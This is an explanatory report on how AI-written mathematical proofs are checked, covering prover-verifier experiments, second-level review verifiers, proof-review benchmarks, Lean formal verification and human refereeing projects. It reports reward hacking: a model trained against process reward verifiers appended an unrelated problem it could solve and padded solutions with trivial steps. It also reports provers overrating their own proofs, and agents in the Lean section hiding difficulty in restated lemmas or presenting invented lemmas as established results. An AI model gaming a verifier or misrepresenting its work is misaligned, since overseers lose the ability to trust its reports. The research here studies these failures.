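A verifier can't challenge a false statement of fact if it doesn't know enough to doubt it. This problem was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. When Haiku questioned Sonnet on these, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often (15.2%) than the ones it didn't accept (22.3%). Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not judge at all.

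A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, answered 513 questions from the exam. 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the others. The difference varied widely between subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89 | 67% | 76.7% | 27.6% |
| Computer science and AI | 66 | 53% | 68.6% | 32.3% |
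| Biology and medicine | 147 | 46% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Physics | 37 | 57% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 25 | 64% | 31.2% | 55.6% |

In engineering, the verifier again accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, though on only 25 questions. Mathematics benefited the most of any subject. Even there, the percentages imply that the verifier accepted 14 of the prover's 35 wrong answers, or 40%. It accepted 85% of the right ones.

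The prover was trying to be right, so the 40% is not a soundness error in the full sense. Sedoc and colleagues say that a prover working strategically against the verifier could defeat the method. They also suggest that users without an answer key can treat a shrinking gap between accepted and other answers as a warning that the problems are beyond the verifier's ability. But calculating that gap requires knowing which answers were right, so a user with a new mathematical claim would get no such warning.

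### Whether more rounds lowered the error

If every round has the same chance of catching a false claim, the error should fall exponentially with the number of rounds. None of these studies tested this directly by changing only the number of questions while keeping the prover and verifier fixed, but the percentages Sedoc and colleagues report for GPQA Diamond allow a rough comparison.

| Prover and verifier | Average rounds | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
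|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and Haiku, standard | 1.7 | 84% | 52% |
| Sonnet and Haiku, strict | 3.0 | 73% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Flash-Lite | 1.9 | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 14.3 | 78% | 29% |

The first two rows fit the theory surprisingly well. If 52% of wrong answers survive 1.7 rounds and the chance of surviving each round is constant, about 31% should survive three rounds, close to the 33% observed. The verifier also accepted fewer right answers, as the theory of fallible verifiers predicts.

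However, the strict version changed the verifier's instructions as well as the number of rounds, and an appendix to the same paper has the opposite result. In those runs, standard deliberation accepted about 14% of wrong answers, and a version that required at least one challenge accepted about 19%. Each set of runs had only about 50 wrong answers, so neither difference is firm evidence.

The last two rows don't fit. At the rate implied by the third row, fewer than one wrong answer in 10,000 would survive 14 rounds, but GPT-5.5-pro accepted 4 of 14 wrong answers. It was a different verifier, and the prover had up to six attempts at each question, whereas the bound covers only a single review. The long exchanges let the verifier approve many more right answers, which improved completeness, while the measured error stayed about the same.

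## Experiments in which one model checks another's review of a proof

The experiments described so far scored verifiers by their verdicts. A verifier that reads a proof in prose also gives reasons, and it can correctly reject a flawed proof but cite an error that isn't there. A prover that revises its proof in response will change a sound step and leave the real error in place. Several groups have therefore tried adding a second verifier to check the first one's review.

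### Rewards for invented flaws

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this design to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model it released in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write and revise candidate proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs, though they don't say how many. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

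They then trained a verifier to write a review of each proof and predict its score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided its review followed the required format. The reasons made no difference, so a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score because of an imaginary error earned the full reward.

To close this loophole, experts also scored a set of reviews, and DeepSeek trained a second-level verifier to predict those scores. It rates a review 0 if all the reported flaws are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If every reported flaw is real, it rates the review 1, or 0.5 if the review describes something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit the flaws. The first-level verifier's new reward is its old reward multiplied by this rating. For a proof that deserves 0, the possible results include these:

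| Review | Old reward | Second-level rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real error, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real error and an invented one, scores it 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error, scores it 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no error, scores it 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating in the last row follows from the second-level verifier's instructions. If a review reports no flaws, the second-level verifier must treat the review's analysis as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. In training, the expert's score stops the first-level verifier from accepting everything. But a new proof has no expert score, and the second-level verifier does not guard against flaws the first-level verifier missed.

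### Better reasons, but not always better verdicts

On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. By its own measure, the second-level verifier made the first verifier's objections more trustworthy, but it did not help the first verifier tell good proofs from bad.

Even the improvement in the reasons given in the reviews is uncertain. The second-level verifier supplied the ratings, and DeepSeek had trained the first-level verifier to earn high ones. The average rating could rise because the reviews became more accurate, or because they changed in other ways that the second-level verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of the reviews before and after training.

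In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did find an effect on verdicts. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a verifier. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a separate test. When the reward also depended on the reasons it gave, it rejected 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

Their second-level verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it compared each review with an expert's written analysis of the same proof. It could therefore penalise a verifier for missing the real error as well as for inventing one.

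### Labelling proofs without experts

As DeepSeek's prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts needed more time to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues reasoned that more reviews would find more errors, and that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. They used both ideas to score new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes several independent reviews of the proof.
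2. The second-level verifier assesses each review that reports a flaw several times. The review counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm its findings.
3. If enough valid reviews agree on the lowest score that any review gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no review reports a flaw that holds up, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

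This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts but give no figure.

The method works well for errors that a verifier notices occasionally. If each independent review has a 10% chance of finding an error, 64 reviews will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time. If the verifier cannot detect the error at all, no review reports it, so the proof receives a score of 1 and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct proof.

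### The competition results

For each of the hardest problems, DeepSeek's final model wrote 64 candidate proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
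| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points (the best human score was 90) |

The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews. On the other problems, the model could usually identify the real flaws in its own attempts. This is independent evidence that the reviews were informative, though it covers only 24 competition problems. It doesn't show how much the second-level verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no competition results for a model trained without one.

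On 91 further problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison deserves less weight because the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, and DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with it.

### Finding the fatal error

AdvancedMathBench, the benchmark by Kong and colleagues, directly measures how well models review proofs. It contains 888 AI-written proofs of problems from university courses, textbooks and doctoral qualifying examinations. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof in full and recorded both *fatal errors*, which break the argument as a whole, and *recoverable errors*, which need only a small repair. A verifier has to find the first fatal error rather than the first error of any kind, because AI-written proofs often contain trivial slips before the fatal one.

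One of the proofs is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. The proof also shows that any shortest curve would have to be a circle, but step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest without having shown that a shortest curve exists. This second error is fatal, so a verifier that objects only to the signs has rejected the proof for the wrong reason.

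The second-level verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compares each review with the expert's notes. A review that fully matches them gets 1 point. One that identifies the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few unfounded objections gets 0.75. A correct verdict with poor reasons gets 0.5, and a wrong verdict gets 0. The table's third column of figures uses these points, and its last column combines them with the corresponding score on valid proofs.

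| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, counting reasons | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 | 57.7 |
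| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 | 46.4 |

Most of these models accept too many invalid proofs. If half the proofs a user checks are invalid, then about 25% of the proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts are invalid, and about 39% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts.

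A reviewer that rejects an invalid proof for a poor reason still earns half a point, so the score that takes reasons into account doesn't give the share of fatal errors found. GPT-5.5-xhigh averaged about 0.75 points for each invalid proof it rejected. It would get that average if it always found the fatal error but always missed something smaller, or if half its reviews were perfect and half had poor reasons.

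Two choices in the benchmark's design affect the error rates in opposite directions. A proof counts as valid only if the experts found neither kind of error, so some of the invalid proofs that models accepted may need only a small repair. Kong and colleagues also selected proofs on which repeated reviews by Intern-S2-Preview-35B disagreed, and removed those that looked trivial to judge. A flawed proof that this model accepted every time would have looked easy to judge, so the benchmark probably contains too few such proofs.

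### How far the benchmark's own judge was tested

The second-level verifier in AdvancedMathBench is one of the weakest models in the table at reviewing proofs itself, but it can check another model's review because it has the expert's answer. Kong and colleagues report that it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time and call the task relatively straightforward with that answer available.

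They don't say how many assessments they compared. The figure could come from 29 agreements in 30, which would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 83% to nearly 100%, or from 290 in 300, which would give about 94% to 98%. Either way, it doesn't measure how well a model can check a review without an expert's answer, as DeepSeek's second-level verifier has to do.

### Criticising one review or collecting more

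A second-level check uses computing power that could instead go to more first-level reviews. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses while producing training data for *process reward models*, which mark each step of a solution as right or wrong.

One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and another, Qwen3-32B, reviewed them. In the second-level method, Qwen3-32B wrote a review, criticised it, and merged the two into a revised review. The criticism could point out errors that the review had missed, as well as reported errors that weren't in the solution. In the voting method, Qwen3-32B wrote 16 separate reviews of each solution and took the majority view, either on the whole solution or on each step.

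The researchers then trained smaller models on the resulting reviews and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first wrong step, if any. The score combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on flawed ones, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. The last two columns below show scores for models that give only a verdict on each step and for models that also write out their reasons.

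| Source of the training reviews | Runs of the reviewing model | Verdicts only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One review, criticised and revised | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then criticism | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step gave the best results but used more than five times as many runs as the second-level method. Criticism gained about 1 point per extra run, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for voting on each step. This doesn't prove that criticism is more efficient, since the first few extra votes may bring most of the benefit. A vote among three reviews would have been the fair comparison, but Rahman and colleagues don't report one. Adding criticism after a vote raised one score by 0.3 and lowered the other by 1.3, so it had no consistent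 benefit there.

These scores also measure the reviews only indirectly, through the models trained on them. For a direct check, the researchers marked 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Voting on each step agreed with their marks 89% of the time, and a single review did so 76% of the time. They don't report an agreement rate for criticism.

Giving the reviewer the correct final answer helped less than voting on each step, with a score of 63.2 compared with 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the reviewer relied too much on the answer, approving bad steps that led to a correct answer and rejecting good steps in solutions that ended with a wrong one.

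### Errors that survive repeated review

Voting can remove mistakes that vary from one review to the next. Figures from Kong and colleagues suggest how many mistakes do not vary. Their best trained verifier rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs in the 94-proof test. They then had it review each proof eight times and accept the proof only if all eight reviews did.

The verifier accepted 15.0% of the invalid proofs in all eight reviews, and these proofs accounted for about two-thirds of the errors missed in a single review. If the reviews had been independent, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight. The verifier's mistaken objections to valid proofs were just as persistent. It accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs in a single review and 79.4% in all eight, but only 19% would have passed all eight if the reviews had been independent. The test was small, but these results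 are very far from what independent reviews would produce.

Runs of one model share these errors. The evidence on errors shared between different models is weaker. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs from the full benchmark, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251. For both models, more than four-fifths of the missed errors were faults in the proof's reasoning or structure, and the most common fault was a step that lacked a needed justification.

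The two models miss similar kinds of error, but these totals don't show whether they miss them in the same proofs. If all 112 proofs are among the 251, Intern-S2-Preview-35B would catch nothing that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed. If there is little overlap, it could be a useful second checker despite being the weaker model.

Skill at writing proofs is also an imperfect guide to skill at checking them. When GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote proofs, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural, yet it overlooked 25 structural errors in other proofs. On problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, models that proved more of them also tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

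### Rereading the proof instead of the review

A second verifier can find flaws the first one missed only if it looks beyond the first one's objections, as the worked count of flags and misses showed. The designs differ in whether the second verifier does this.

| System | What the second-level verifier does | Same model as the first? | Can it catch a missed flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Judges the flaws reported in the review | Yes, in the final version | No |
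| ScalePRM | Criticises and revises the whole review | Yes | Yes |
| AdvancedMathBench | Compares the review with an expert's notes | No, except when it marks its own reviews | Yes, using the expert's notes |
| Two gpt-5 verifiers | Rereads the proof | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes the system by Le Duc and Liberti, in which gpt-5 also wrote the proofs. A verifier either accepted a proof or listed its flaws, and the prover could revise it for up to 15 rounds. A second verifier, with a slightly different prompt, read the proof without relying on the first one's review. Every round used new copies of the model so that earlier mistakes would not influence them.

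The system produced proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Le Duc and Liberti judged all five correct. It also produced arguments meant to settle 20 of 66 conjectures about *cyclic numbers*. A positive integer n is cyclic if it shares no factor greater than 1 with the count of smaller positive integers that share no such factor with n. For 15 this count is 8, and 15 and 8 share no factor greater than 1, so 15 is cyclic.

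A mathematician had already settled five of the 20, and a filing error left those five results unassessed. Le Duc and Liberti, who are not specialists in this field, judged 13 of the other 15 arguments correct and two incorrect. Specialists had already overturned some arguments that the two had believed, and had not finished checking the list. In November 2025, Le Duc and Liberti warned readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet.

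Some of the accepted arguments also proved less than the conjecture claimed. For example, one showed that a statement holds for all numbers beyond some unknown point, although the conjecture covers every number. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a later design, addresses this kind of mismatch by having a final verifier reread the assembled proof against the original problem. This verifier also has the reviews of the proof's parts, and it rejects the proof if it finds a single concrete fatal flaw.

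Le Duc and Liberti don't report how many flaws the second verifier caught that the first had missed. Resubmission may have undone some of the second verifier's benefit, because each of the 15 rounds gave a flawed proof another chance to be accepted.

The researchers had planned to settle the matter with Lean, after a person checked that the formal statement matched the original. But gpt-5 was poor at translating its proofs into Lean, so people had to do much of the work. To save effort, the researchers at first let the Lean version assume any step the software could find through a web search. Lean could then confirm only that the rest of the argument followed from those assumptions.

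### Provers that learn to please the verifier

Unlike some prover-verifier games, none of these studies deliberately trained a prover to get false proofs accepted, but ordinary training that rewards a prover for a verifier's approval can have a similar effect.

Rahman and colleagues saw this happen when they used their process reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add an unrelated one that it could already solve. The verifier graded the added problem and gave full credit. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum with two of the three verifiers, while accuracy on separate tests fell to nearly zero. In another version, the reward partly depended on the share of correct steps, and the model padded its solutions with trivial steps, lengthening one solution from 19 steps to 39.

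The researchers noticed the first trick because the tests had known answers. They prevented it by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With that rule, a model trained with the best verifier averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers.

DeepSeek's prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. To reward honest self-assessment directly, Shao and colleagues required the prover to submit a review with each proof. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on whether the prover's own score matched the verifier's and whether its review passed the second-level check. A prover that submitted a wrong proof and accurately described the error could receive 0.24, while one that rated the wrong proof as correct received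 nothing.

These incentives reverse when the verifier misses the error and scores the proof 1. A prover that has found the error then gets the full reward of 1 if it calls the proof correct anyway, but only 0.76 if it points out the error and scores its proof 0.

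## How AI-written mathematics is checked in practice

When a model produces a claimed proof of a new theorem, people can check a formal version with a program, have another model review the argument, or send it to human referees. Formal proof checking is the closest of these to the exact verifiers in the theory.

### What the Lean kernel checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. The author usually writes the proof as a series of commands called *tactics*, which Lean turns into a complete argument in a small core language. Lean's kernel then checks that every step of this argument follows from the definitions and axioms. A faulty tactic can't get a bad proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

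In Lean, an author can leave a gap by writing *sorry* in place of a proof. Lean accepts the step with a warning, so a prover can plan a long argument before filling in the details. The theorem remains unproved until someone fills every gap.

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that starts from a theorem already stated in Lean. One language model, the Prover, outlines a proof, writes each step in Lean with *sorry* as a placeholder for its proof, and then replaces the placeholders one by one. Another model, the Verifier, compiles the finished file. It passes the proof only if Lean reports no errors and the file contains neither *sorry* nor the equivalent command *admit*. If the proof fails, a third model sends the errors back to the Prover.

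Breen and colleagues included the Verifier because the Prover, which can run the same Lean check itself, sometimes ran out of steps or stopped while errors remained.

A file could satisfy the Verifier's two conditions even if the Prover had weakened the theorem it was given or added an axiom that assumes the conclusion. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, marks the parts of the file that its agents may edit. At the end, a validator checks that the problem statement has not changed in an unsafe way.

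### The case for relying on formal proof

DeepMind used AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The system solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

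A Lean proof can be checked without questioning the system that wrote it, because the proof is a written certificate, like the two coefficients that prove a greatest common divisor. If Lean's kernel has no bugs, the soundness error for the formal statement is zero against every prover, so cross-examination could not lower it.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) argues that a formal proof, rather than prose, should guarantee a result, especially when AI discovered the proof. It cites an earlier DeepMind project on Erdős problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct".

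Formal proof also exposes evasion. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of failed attempts and found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Prompting it not to do this didn't help. In other attempts, the agent invented lemmas and described them as established results. A reader might overlook such a lemma in prose, but in Lean it stays marked *sorry* and the proof fails.

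### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the idea behind it. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is false in Lean, because the left side is 3 when a = 2 and b = 3. Someone who carelessly formalised this familiar rule could receive a valid disproof of the formal version. Mistaken assumptions can have the opposite effect, because if nothing satisfies them, the theorem is true whatever it concludes.

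DeepMind's agent exposed a similar issue in Erdős problem 125. The problem concerns sums a + b, where a uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b uses only those digits in base 4. It asks whether these sums have positive density, roughly whether they make up a positive share of all natural numbers.

The *natural density* of a set of positive integers is the value that the set's share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. It does not exist if the share never settles. *Lower density* is the lowest value that the share keeps coming close to, and it always exists. The agent first found a proof that used natural density, which led to a clarification that the problem should refer to lower density. The agent then proved that the lower density is zero.

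After each solution, experts on the DeepMind team checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem. This check matters because a search for proofs can favour faulty statements. Suppose 5% of 400 statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy to prove, and the model can prove 2.5% of the others, which is about DeepMind's success rate. The model would produce 20 proofs of wrong statements and about ten of right ones, and Lean's kernel would accept all of them.

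For the number sequences, a language model wrote the Lean statements. The agent first had to prove *test lemmas*, which confirmed that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. Such tests can miss a definition that gives wrong terms later. For example, joining points on a circle divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31 regions as points are added, so this sequence could pass five tests as a definition of the powers of two. The team also reviewed the 44 results by hand.

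Models can do part of this comparison. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models this way on a benchmark of 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. A model translated each Lean statement back into prose without seeing the original. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had to agree that the translation matched the original and that the Lean statement was not trivially true.

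Hiding the original from the translator is like questioning a separate copy of a prover. But both reviewers may misread the same definition, and Yang and colleagues describe the 221 statements that passed as provisional.

The public leaderboard run by Lean also uses a program to check solutions automatically, but new problem statements go through a review first. The chain of checkers for a formal proof therefore ends with a small program that checks the argument and a fallible reader who checks the statement.

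### Cost and length

The 221 provisional statements cover only 55.5% of the benchmark and come without proofs. Writing the proofs takes much more work. The system in *LeanMarathon* needed about 27,000 lines of Lean to formalise seven theorems from two papers. Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent available to the project, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Formalising a proof can also reveal errors. A cryptography researcher using Ax-Prover took two days to formalise a result about a *branch number*, a property of matrices used in ciphers, and found a subtle gap in the informal argument.

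Formal proofs take a lot of work, which is a reason to use easier checks on less important claims, but those checks are less reliable. A user who replaces Lean with well-chosen questions generated by a language model saves work but gives up the proved bound.

Proof length is a stronger reason to keep cross-examination. Lean's kernel has to process every step, and some claims have no known proof short enough to write out. Sumcheck can verify such a claim if it concerns a huge sum and a prover can compute the answers. Sumcheck doesn't relativise, but that doesn't matter here because both parties can write the claim out as a computation. Lean could check the proof that sumcheck's soundness error is small, but a successful run would still give very strong statistical evidence that the sum is correct, not a formal proof. The argument from length doesn't apply to results such as DeepMind's, whose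 proofs already fit in a Lean file.

### When another model reviews the proof

Many AI-written proofs have no Lean version. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues tested models on ordinary conjectures instead of selected ones. They drew 200 at random from recent mathematics papers and gave each to GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave the unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

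The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of each model then reviewed that model's answers, with access to the full paper, and 84% of the answers passed. All 17 answers from GPT-6 Astra Pro passed, but the review alone can't show whether they are all correct or the model misses the kind of mistake it makes.

No expert confirmed any of the answers as part of the study. Jenne and colleagues looked through the reviews for obvious problems but left proper verification to others. They warn against treating the pass rate as the rate at which models solve open problems.

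The study also found that informal statements can differ from what their authors meant. The proposed counterexamples included the trivial group, which has a single element, and a network with a single point. A conjecture's authors may well have meant to exclude such cases without saying so. The model had been prompted to interpret statements in the spirit their authors intended, but it labelled the single-point network a "literal counterexample".

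The main experiments in TCSAlgBench, published in September 2026, used a stricter review of prose proofs:

1. A model checks that each result cited from earlier work matches its source.
2. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 read the proof and the problem, and the proof passes if at least two accept it.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores the same proofs again, to show how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

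A vote among three runs of the same model doesn't catch errors that all three make. Different models can also share errors. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), 11 models reviewed 200 papers with 717 known issues, and all 11 missed the same 72.

TCSAlgBench reports that one author read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out many errors. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. The ten proofs also came from a single model, and the check did not measure how many correct proofs the voters rejected.

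### First Proof and human referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. It began in February 2026 as an informal challenge with ten problems and a one-week deadline. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported that the organisers wanted independent evidence because AI companies were writing most of the papers about their own systems.

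In the organisers' own trials, a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its proof was correct. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and claimed that six of its answers were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. In *first proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used human judgement to choose some answers from several attempts and that the process was not properly controlled.

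Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the February answers were nearly impossible to check, and that it was hard to tell how much people had helped the models. For the next round, in June, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

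The four systems in that round produced 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the solutions often treated routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.

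The systems had one attempt and no further interaction, so the referees could ask one another for mathematical clarification but could not question the prover. It would be useful to let a referee ask a fresh copy of the model to prove a doubtful step, because the answer might show whether the step was easy or the argument had a gap.

Human referees also disagree with each other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June reports into a test for automatic graders, keeping only the proofs the referees agreed on.

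In October, a third round tested five systems on ten new problems. For the first time, a wrong answer could score below zero, which gave systems a reason to withhold doubtful answers. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results.

| System | Main model or models | Problems solved, of 10 |
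|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, without added software | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege withheld five of its ten answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right. Withholding answers reduced the number of errors Siege submitted, but it did not make the remaining answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's.

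Referees also judged attribution, which the kernel does not check. According to First Proof (2026), four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

### OpenAI's releases

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. A formal proof would not have prevented this mistake, because Lean, which can verify that a theorem is true, cannot check whether it is new.

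In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The results came with Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements expressed the original problems. Scientific American later reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

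On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

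Three withdrawals soon reduced the total to 719. All three manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, as one would expect if formal checking had removed faulty arguments from the other group. But withdrawals reflect only problems that someone noticed. To estimate an error rate, experts would have to read a random sample of manuscripts in full and, for those with Lean proofs, also check the formal statements.

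In June, First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about one and a half expert-days per solution. At that rate, reading all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days. Lean proofs could remove much of this work, but someone would still have to read the manuscripts to judge what each theorem says and whether it is new.

### Questions without an error bound

None of these workflows combines questions to the prover with a proved limit on its chance of getting a false claim accepted.

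| Practice | Exchange with the prover | Final check | Bound on false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-Prover and AlphaProof Nexus | Lean reports errors during the search | Lean | Zero for the formal statement, if the checking software is correct |
| Random conjectures | None about a finished answer | New instance of the same model | None |
| TCSAlgBench | Up to ten rounds of criticism in the discussion tests | Three model votes | None |
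| First Proof | None | Two or three human referees | None |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mostly a single prompt | Lean for many of them | As for Lean where used, otherwise none |

The exchange between prover and critic in TCSAlgBench looks most like an interactive proof, but the critic is a learned verifier, and the exchange mainly helps the prover improve its argument. The benchmark also counts a theorem as proved if any of several runs passes, which gives a prover several chances to get a false proof accepted, just as resubmitting rejected answers would.

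These records can establish that particular AI-written theorems are correct, and they reveal common faults, but they can't show how many errors got past every check or which part of a workflow made it succeed. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but it also used more models and cost $1,888 instead of $36. Rounds of First Proof are also hard to compare because the problems and most of the systems changed.

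TCSAlgBench did control some of these differences by giving four workflows the same model and the same limit on model calls. Over five runs, the best workflow, which repeatedly revised a plan of lemmas, had proofs accepted for 25.4% of the theorems. But the three votes decided whether a proof was accepted, so a workflow could raise its score by finding more correct proofs or by writing false ones that the voters failed to catch.
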